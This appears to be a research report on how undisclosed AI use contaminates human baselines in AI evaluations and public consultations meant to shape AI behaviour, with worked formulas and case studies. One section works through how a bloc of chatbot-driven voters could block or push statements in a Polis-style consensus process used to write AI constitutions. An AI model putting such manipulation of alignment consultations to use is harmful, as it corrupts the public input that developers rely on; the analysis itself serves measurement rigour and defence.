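In the routing study by Xu and colleagues, individual participants averaged 43.5% and GPT-5-mini 68.9%, a gap of 25.4 points. If those are the true scores and c is 0.3, the observed human score would be

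0.7 × 43.5 + 0.3 × 68.9 = 51.1

and the gap would shrink to 17.8 points. Recruiting more people would not help. The confidence interval would get narrower, but around the wrong number.

The baseline would also rise as chatbots improved. With H at 43.5 and c at 0.3, participants who copy from a model that scores 50% appear to score 45.5%. If they later copy from one that scores 90%, they appear to score 57.5%, although their own ability hasn't changed. A developer who repeated the test every year might mistakenly conclude that people had become more capable.

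If the model under test does worse than people, copying its answers lowers the human baseline. Suppose people score 80% on their own and the model scores 60%. If 30% of the human answers are copied from the model, the observed human score is 74%, and the model seems to trail by 14 points instead of 20. When the model does better than people, copying raises the baseline and makes the model's lead look smaller than it is.

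Copying from the tested model can't reverse the ranking, because 1 − c is never negative. Copying from a stronger model can. Let B be the stronger model's score. People then appear to beat the tested model if

c > (A − H) / (B − H)

Suppose a small company's model scores 50%, people score 43.5% unaided, and the participants' chatbot scores 68.9%. If 26% of the participants' answers came from the chatbot, the measured human score would be higher than the model's. This could matter for developers of small or cheap models, whose participants probably have access to better chatbots.

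These formulas assume that people copy at random. In general, the measured gap shrinks by c times the model's average advantage on the questions where people copy. If the model leads by 10 points on the easy half of a test and by 40 on the hard half, the true gap is 25. If people copy 30% of answers at random, the measured gap is 17.5, but if all the copied answers are on the hard half, it is 13.

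AI use distorts human baselines less when the questions are also hard for the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, Xu's participants averaged 9.5% and GPT-5-mini 19.3%. If AI use were random and c were 0.3, it would hide about 3 points of the gap on this exam, compared with 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The participants were members of the public, so their scores on either benchmark do not show how specialists would do, with or without AI.

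A low human score also limits how much copying can have taken place. Participants averaged 38.3% on GPQA Diamond and the model 68.2%. The questions have four options, so even if everyone who didn't copy was guessing, c could be no higher than

(38.3 − 25) / (68.2 − 25) = 31%

for copying at random from a chatbot as good as GPT-5-mini. The ceiling would be higher for a weaker chatbot.

Some participants use the chatbot's answer as a starting point and check it instead of copying it. For them, A in the formula should be the score that people achieve with AI help, which may be lower or higher than the model's own. If it is higher, hidden AI use could make people appear to score higher than the model when they would score lower without help.

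### When the baseline is a time

Some evaluations record how long people take instead of how many questions they get right. The best-known are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

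If AI makes people s times as fast and they secretly use it in a share c of the timed attempts, the geometric mean of a task that really takes time T is

T / s^c

If s is 2.11, the ratio that Nadgir and colleagues measured, and c is 0.3, the divisor is 1.25, so a task that takes eight hours without AI is rated at 6.4 hours. If this happens on every task, every model's horizon is also divided by 1.25. The models then look less capable than they are, as they also do when people copy AI answers on a test where the models outperform people.

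If AI use divides every model's measured horizon by the same number, the trend doesn't change. But people may be more tempted to use AI on long tasks. Suppose one model has a true horizon of one hour and a later one has a true horizon of 16 hours, which is four doublings. If nobody uses AI on the one-hour tasks and 60% of attempts at the 16-hour tasks involve it, the later model's measured horizon is about 10 hours. That is only 3.35 doublings, so each doubling appears to take 19% longer than it really does.

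ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR's stronger participants had worked on the harder tasks, a pattern that might change the doubling time. AI use that increases with task length would have a similar effect.

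METR's tasks may not all use the same kind of human baseline. Some come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and the forum post *weirdml time horizons* notes that the people timed on RE-Bench were allowed to use language models. By contrast, the baseline for the post's own benchmark, WeirdML, is a typical AI researcher working without AI. METR's general description is that people get the same instructions and "affordances" as the agents, but it does not specify whether affordances include chatbots.

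Participants' access to AI matters more as tasks get longer. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that models' skills relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A reader therefore needs to know what tools the timed participants could use before comparing time horizons from different benchmarks.

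### What developers disclose about their baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines in published evaluations, using a checklist drawn from research on measurement and on AI testing. They argue that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between humans and models, although developers often claim that their models are "super-human".

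Their recommendations helped shape STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. They cite Wei, Paskov and colleagues on several common weaknesses. Samples are often too small, some reports put a model "above human average" without saying which humans, and researchers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money.

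For partial credit under STREAM, a developer must report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how long they were allowed, and what resources they had. For full credit, the developer must also report how participants were recruited and motivated, how long they actually spent on a typical question, the uncertainty in their scores, any important differences between their test and the model's, and any evidence that they ignored the instructions. The developer's own report must include all this, even if someone else collected the baseline. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

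The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen experts take a test with "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools". They have eight hours and earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. They work remotely, and the example doesn't describe how anyone made sure that they avoided AI. The requirement itself doesn't mention chatbots. It covers resources, with internet access and biological design tools as examples, so a developer could arguably satisfy it with the words "internet access".

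In a safety test, this omission could lead to the wrong decision. McCaslin and colleagues point out that unmotivated participants produce a baseline that is too low, which exaggerates the risk from the model. Participants who copy from a stronger model raise the baseline, which understates the risk. The experts in the example average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 75% would be above that interval. But if 30% of the experts' answers came from that model, their average would rise to 65.9%. An interval of the same width would then reach 76%, and the developer might report that the model was not clearly better than experts.

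### People who will not work without AI

Another problem is that some people refuse to take part in a study that strictly bans AI. METR (2026) reported this in February after trying to repeat a study of how AI affects programmers' speed. The original study, which covered February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

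The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The data covers more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

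METR doesn't trust these figures, because a growing number of developers turned down the study to avoid doing half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another never completed any of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the reluctance.

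Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. Across all ten tasks, it saves

(7 × 1 + 3 × 8) / 100 = 31%

of the time. If the developer submits only the first seven, the study finds a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, though it adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected.

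The same selection can distort any baseline that requires people to work without AI. The likely direction of the error is harder to predict for test scores than for completion times. The remaining participants will score too low if the people who refuse are unusually capable, but too high if people refuse because they have come to depend on AI. METR's time horizons use only successful attempts, so if people abandon the slowest tasks when they can't use AI, the average completion time will be too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

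Even participants who agree to work without AI may be out of practice. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. An out-of-practice participant's score fairly measures what people can do without AI today, but not what they could do before they had it. These participants also have more reason than most to break the rule against using AI, so a researcher who persuades reluctant people to take part may replace selection bias with contamination.

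METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might lead more people to follow the rules, and fixed tasks, which would prevent participants from choosing their own. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also prevent them from choosing tasks based on whether they could use AI, but it would probably drive away more people.

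A later pilot compares people using different AI models instead of asking some to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly gave them one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This design can track the difference between successive models, but it can't measure what people would have achieved without AI.

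### The case for testing people and AI together

If people now do most of their work with AI, their performance without it may be the wrong baseline. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should mainly measure how much better people perform with a model. They worry that testing models against people encourages companies to build models that replace workers. They also cite evidence that the most accurate model isn't always the best partner, because people may struggle to predict its errors.

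One proposal keeps tests of models on their own, which it describes as fast, cheap and suitable for basic screening. It adds two more stages, one with simulated or simplified teams for quick development and one with real participants for systems close to release. It also treats tests for dangerous abilities as tests of a person with a model, since the worry is what someone could do with the model's help. Such a test needs both an ordinary-tools baseline and an AI-assisted one, and hidden AI use in the ordinary-tools group would make the model's contribution look smaller.

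*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) openly let its human participants use AI. The benchmark tests how well a model does the job of an applied scientist, who finds out what a business needs and builds an AI agent for it. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a target of four hours, and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Opus 4.8. The table compares their scores with those of Opus 4.8 working alone. A perfect score is 1.

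| What the agent had to do | People with Claude Code | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turn customer calls into records | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Make presentation slides | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Handle airline customers | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about sales and customers | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Handle bank customers | 0.15 | 0.09 |

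People with AI averaged 0.58 and the model alone 0.54. With two human attempts per task, that difference could easily be chance. The model's figures also leave out failed builds, which favours the model, and people had different software, which may have helped them. The difference was clearer in questioning the simulated client, where people do seem to have contributed something that the model lacked. They drew out 83% of the requirements that the client would reveal only if asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model, Opus 5.

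Srivastava and colleagues introduce this comparison by saying that "non-AI baselines are rare", and they call the result a human baseline. They disclose the use of Claude Code, so a careful reader won't be misled. But someone who copied the human column into another paper could end up presenting an AI-assisted score as evidence about people alone.

In some AI-assisted tests, the person contributes very little. Nadgir and colleagues report that in 19 of the 25 sessions in which people used the agent, it did all the work apart from the initial set-up. A baseline from those sessions would mostly measure the agent's own performance, so comparing the agent with it would reveal little about the agent or the people.

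*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranked GPT-4o, working alone, 14th among 29 teams in a data science competition. An agent built on Claude Code did better but was still well below the best teams. The report attributes this gap to the advantage of combining people with AI. Both systems are now old, and AI-assisted baselines become outdated quickly because the participants' tools improve along with the models under test. A developer who reuses such a baseline has to say which model the participants had.

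Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real participants are slow and expensive. One solution they propose is to train models to stand in for participants during early development, though they warn that these models probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and variety. Using them for rough screening is reasonable, but if a developer reported their results as a human baseline, c would be 1.

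AI-assisted baselines are better for deciding how to deploy a model, but they can't replace the other two. Finding out whether models have overtaken human reasoning, or how much AI has changed a job, still requires people who worked without AI.

### Ways to get a cleaner baseline

Supervision is the most direct way to prevent hidden AI use. Participants work at a test centre, or on a computer that blocks chatbots, while someone watches. This is expensive. In STREAM's example, the experts' basic pay alone would be 15 × 8 × $200 = $24,000. Supervision is also impractical for tasks that take several days, and it does not help when people refuse to work without AI.

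A developer could supervise part of the sample and use it to estimate c for the rest. If supervised participants score 43.5%, remote ones score 51.1% and the model scores 68.9%, then

c = (51.1 − 43.5) / (68.9 − 43.5) = 0.30

Estimating c to within 8 percentage points would take about 1,100 supervised answers, even if the other two scores were exact and every answer were independent. People may try harder when someone is watching, which would make the estimate of c too low. The calculation also assumes that remote participants copied from the tested model or one equally good.

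Human baselines from before chatbots became common avoid this problem. People's unaided ability on a fixed test probably changes slowly, and McCaslin and colleagues consider human performance a steadier reference point than the latest model's score. But these baselines exist only for old tests, many of which are now too easy for leading models to be informative. New tests for stronger models need new participants, who all have access to AI. Old baselines that allowed ordinary tools are also hard to reproduce, because search engines now write answers and didn't then.

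Reporting participants' tool access takes almost no effort and would prevent the simplest misunderstandings, but many researchers leave out even basic details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers from 2023 to 2025 on computer-generated text described their human evaluations. It found that researchers often omitted important criteria, even though it counted a criterion as reported if a paper gave any information on it, however inadequate.

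A useful description of a baseline would state whether participants could use AI, including AI search summaries, and if so, which model. If they couldn't, it would describe how the researchers enforced the rule and include how many violations they found. It would also include how many people declined to take part or dropped out because of the rule, since METR's experience suggests that many may.

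Researchers who can't rule out hidden AI use can still show how much it would affect the gap between humans and the model. If a share c of the human answers was copied at random from the tested model, the true gap is the observed gap divided by 1 − c. An observed gap of 17.8 points would mean a true gap of 19.8 points if c were 0.1, 25.4 if it were 0.3 and 35.6 if it were 0.5.

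## AI-written answers in public consultations about AI behaviour

Unlike a human baseline, which records what people can do, a consultation about how an AI system should behave records what they want. A model's answer can't replace that, however good it is. Developers hold such consultations to pursue pluralistic alignment, the aim that an AI system reflect the differing values of many people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to pursue it. A developer can adapt the system to each user, combine people's preferences with voting rules, or make the system's answers match the spread of opinion. All of these need data that shows how people differ, and copying from a chatbot tends to remove that information.

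### How three projects asked the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and write new ones for others to vote on. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

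Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis then sorted the voters into two opinion groups and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

GAC = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand, reworded them as instructions, and trained a model on the result with Constitutional AI.

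Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers' shorter account, says that they removed invalid participants but mentions no check on AI use. Their screening questions admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read about it, who were probably more likely than most to have access to a chatbot. The organisers thought the public's principles were largely "self-generated" because few came from existing publications, but the same could be true of sentences written by a chatbot. Errors in the statements, such as "AI should be humans helpers", are better evidence of human authorship.

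OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed five to 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four model-written answers, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and wrote their own. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

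OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. Staff made the final decisions, and nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's account doesn't mention checking whether participants used AI to answer.

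PRISM, one of the datasets in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, collects opinions without turning them into rules. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI, and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose the topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four replies to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every rating to the participant's profile, so later researchers can decide how to combine the ratings.

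Before the survey began, Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting model-written responses. This probably helped, but some workers in the EPFL researchers' experiment on Prolific used a model even when told not to.

### What copying does to votes, proposals and ratings

**Votes.** Group-aware consensus magnifies the effect of copied votes because it multiplies the groups' shares. Suppose 80% of each group agrees with a statement, for a score of 0.64, which was also the average in the Anthropic project. If 30% of the votes in both groups come from a chatbot that agrees, the share in each group rises to

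0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

and the score to 0.74, enough for the statement to enter the constitution. If the chatbot disagrees, the score falls to 0.31.

A model-written proposal does less harm than a vote copied from a model, because people still decide whether they agree with the proposal. Removing duplicates also limits what anyone can gain by submitting the same idea repeatedly. But if participants ask a chatbot for ideas, an unusual concern may never reach the ballot. Moderation could add to this problem. The organisers rewrote clumsy statements where they could but removed those too badly phrased to understand, and chatbot-written statements would rarely be removed for that reason.

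Free-text answers influence the outcome more directly in OpenAI's process, where participants' reasons count as support for a change. If several people paste in a chatbot's reasons, the model that reads them may find support for a rule that few participants had thought about.

**Ratings and rankings.** Copied rankings could make the public appear to agree with the developer. Suppose people agree with OpenAI's ranking model 75% of the time and their chatbot agrees with it 95% of the time. If a quarter of the rankings come from the chatbot, measured agreement is

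0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.80

which happens to be the figure OpenAI reported. This doesn't mean that the real figure was 75%, only that the published agreement rate can't rule it out. The missing disagreements would matter more than the five points, since OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec where participants and its ranking model disagreed.

In conversations such as PRISM's, the participant's choice of subject is also data, and AI suggestions can contaminate it. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a controversial topic may get a familiar debate instead of the dispute that divides their own town.

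Even honest ratings can miss a preference if none of the replies on offer expresses it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but ratings can't show this if the model writes only secular replies. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose between replies that expressed different values, and had 21 models answer the same prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

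The models could generate replies reflecting other values when prompted. Instructing them to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

### When many voters are nearly identical

To find opinion groups, Polis first uses principal components analysis to place voters on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. It then uses k-means to divide them into groups, keeping each voter as close as possible to the centre of their group. Grouping protects minorities, because a statement that a small group firmly rejects gets a low score even if most voters like it. But the calculation cannot distinguish a group of like-minded people from people who asked the same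 chatbot.

No published study appears to have tested how Polis responds to many near-identical voters, but its formula gives a good idea of the effect. Suppose 1,000 people form one group of 700 and another of 300. A divisive statement is supported by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one, and a popular statement by 90% and 85% respectively. Then 200 participants join, all using votes from one chatbot, and they agree with the divisive statement and reject the popular one.

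| Where the 200 end up | Score of the divisive statement | Score of the popular statement |
|---|---|---|
| They don't take part | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| In a third group of their own | 0.29 | about 0 |
| In the smaller human group | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| In one of two groups, with all 1,000 people in the other | 0.76 | about 0 |

The 200 can block the popular statement in every arrangement, although they are only a sixth of the voters. They can get the divisive statement past the 0.723 cutoff only if the clustering puts all the people in one group, which removes the separate group that protected the 300.

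That last arrangement can occur if Polis divides participants into two groups and the 200 are far enough from everyone else. If each group is treated as a single point on the map, k-means puts both human groups in one cluster once the chatbot's voters are about 1.3 times as far from each human group as the human groups are from each other. If the chatbot gives balanced answers, its voters might instead fall between the two human groups and be clustered with one of them. Organisers could look for unusually tight clusters and recalculate the scores without them, but they might exclude members of a community that really does agree.

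### How a minority view can disappear

Suppose 12% of people think that a chatbot should offer religious comfort to grieving users who mention their faith. The organisers ask an open question about grief and report every view that appears in at least 10% of the answers. Models express this view in only 2% of the drafts they write, and participants submit such drafts as 30% of all answers. The share of answers that contain the view is

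0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 2% = 9%

and the report leaves it out. The view falls below the threshold once c exceeds 20%.

If 1,000 people write their own answers, a view held by 12% of people has about a 2% chance of appearing in fewer than 10% of the answers. If models draft 30% of the answers, that chance is about 85%, and collecting more answers would raise it further.

The example assumes that people who hold the view are no more likely than others to use a model. If half of them use one, while overall use stays at 30%, the recorded share drops to 6.6%. The example also assumes that they accept whatever the model writes. If half of the people who hold the view and use a model tell it their view and it writes that down, the view appears in 10.8% of all answers and stays in the report.

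### Who is behind a submission

The organisers could receive the same paragraph about religious comfort in three ways. A woman who holds the view it expresses might ask a chatbot to put it into good English. A man with no opinion might ask the chatbot what to say and submit its answer. A company might also generate the paragraph and attach the name of someone who has never heard of the consultation.

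The woman's answer records her opinion, and only its wording is contaminated. The man's answer records the chatbot's opinion as his, unless he read the argument and came to agree with it. The company's submission records nobody's opinion, and it is also poisoning if the aim is to change the result. On Coyne's authority model, a contribution counts because of who makes it, so these differences matter even if the three texts are identical.

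How much of an answer a model wrote is a poor guide to whose view the answer expresses. A participant could fully agree with an answer written entirely by a model, or could type an answer by hand after copying its central idea from a chatbot. To tell these cases apart, an organiser has to ask the participants, for instance in a short follow-up interview about why they hold the view.

The case for accepting answers like the woman's is strong. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that models can explain complicated rules, help people write in official language and make dealing with an institution less stressful. They cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini involve help with government. Fees, identity checks and in-person appointments keep out unwanted submissions but also deter people who are poor or less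 comfortable with computers.

A ban on AI help could distort the result as much as contamination does. Suppose 900 people can write an answer unaided, and 10% of them hold a certain view. Another 100 can take part only with a model's help, and 30% of them hold it. With a ban, the recorded share is 10%. If the model is allowed and faithfully writes what the extra people think, the share is 12%, the true figure for all 1,000. But if they submit the model's default drafts, 2% of which contain the view, the share is 9.2%, which is further from the true figure than the result under a ban.

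Organisers can reduce the need for outside chatbots by accepting spoken answers or answers in any language and arranging the translation themselves. OpenAI did part of this by letting participants explain their rankings in their own language, though they had to read English.

### What happened in government consultations

Governments have more experience with model-written submissions than AI developers do. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a public service received more requests, or more complex ones, and officials or another credible source attributed the change to AI. The cases include comments on Japan's energy plan, environmental assessments in Germany and local development plans in the UK. In 87% of the cases, the cause was text that takes little effort to produce and that people apparently submitted by hand. The researchers saw no sign yet of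 agents using the websites on their own.

These cases don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT, and the sample includes only cases where someone had publicly blamed AI. It therefore probably misses many others, especially on forms with short answers, where model-written submissions look like human-written ones.

Authorities mostly responded with small measures. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address, and authorities in both Japan and Germany dismissed submissions in batches. UK officials introduced AI tools to analyse the comments. Schmitz and colleagues think such measures generally work, but dismissing a batch because it looks machine-written also discards submissions from people who used a model to express their own views.

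A July 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles comments on proposed tax rules. A 2023 proposal on digital assets drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written "spam" would make their own concerns harder to hear. The IRS has software that finds duplicates, but its officials noted that AI words the same point differently for each person. The agency has no way to identify AI-written comments and no policy for handling them, and it has to consider every unique comment whether or not AI wrote it.

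The law requires US agencies to consider the points that commenters raise, not to follow the majority. A thousand versions of one argument therefore take up staff time but needn't change the decision. Opinion surveys and votes are more vulnerable because they count every version, so each one changes the result.

The number of comments may also influence elected boards. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against a plan to discourage gas heaters, after more than 20,000 emails opposing it arrived through CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Most items on the agency's agenda attract only a handful of comments, if any. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology, the agency asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written to it.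 Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Planning Magazine puts the sample at roughly 175 people.

Three out of five would be alarming in a larger sample, but with only five replies the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the emails, and CiviClick did not explain how it had used AI. The evidence also doesn't establish the headline's claim that the comments swayed the decision, because almost 40 local governments opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board agreed 7–4 after the vote to consider less strict options. The agency has since considered requiring human verification.

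Older fake-comment campaigns were easier to detect. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million fake comments against net neutrality rules. According to the Brennan Center, regulators noticed only because hundreds of thousands of them were so similar. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) describes bot-written comments, produced by a researcher named Weiss, that people could not distinguish from other comments by reading them.

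Organisers may still be able to detect model-written text in a large set of answers, even if they can't tell whether a model wrote any particular one. In Rilla and colleagues' test of nine survey agents, free-text answers distinguished the agents from people better than timing or self-reports did. That comparison relied on answers from 3,242 people, and a consultation on a new subject has no such reference set unless organisers first interview some participants in person.

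### AI mediators and AI summaries

Some consultations openly use a model in the deliberation. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, the members rank and criticise them, and the model revises the winning draft.

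An AI mediator's drafts don't contaminate the data if the organisers keep them separate from the participants' opinions. The organisers then know which words came from the model, and the people whose views it combined can reject the result. OpenAI's process also used models openly, but its participants had no such chance to correct the proposed rules. A mediator can still favour bland statements that leave out a minority's main concern, so readers need the original opinions to judge those statements.

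Open mediation doesn't prevent people from submitting a chatbot's opinions as their own. If a third of the members paste in a chatbot's view, the mediator will look for common ground that includes that view. Members might also have a chatbot rank the drafts, and it may well rank text written by another model higher.

Governments are also using models to summarise what people submit. According to Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?*, the UK government puts the cost of one such analysis at £240 plus 22 hours of expert checks, and estimates that wider use could save 75,000 days of manual work a year. Canada used AI to analyse the public's answers to its consultation on AI, along with 32 papers and reports from an expert committee. The legal scholar Geist (2026) notes that the government published the experts' work but not the public's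 answers. Outsiders can therefore check the government's summary against what the experts wrote, but they can't check it against the public's answers or look for signs that a model wrote some of them.
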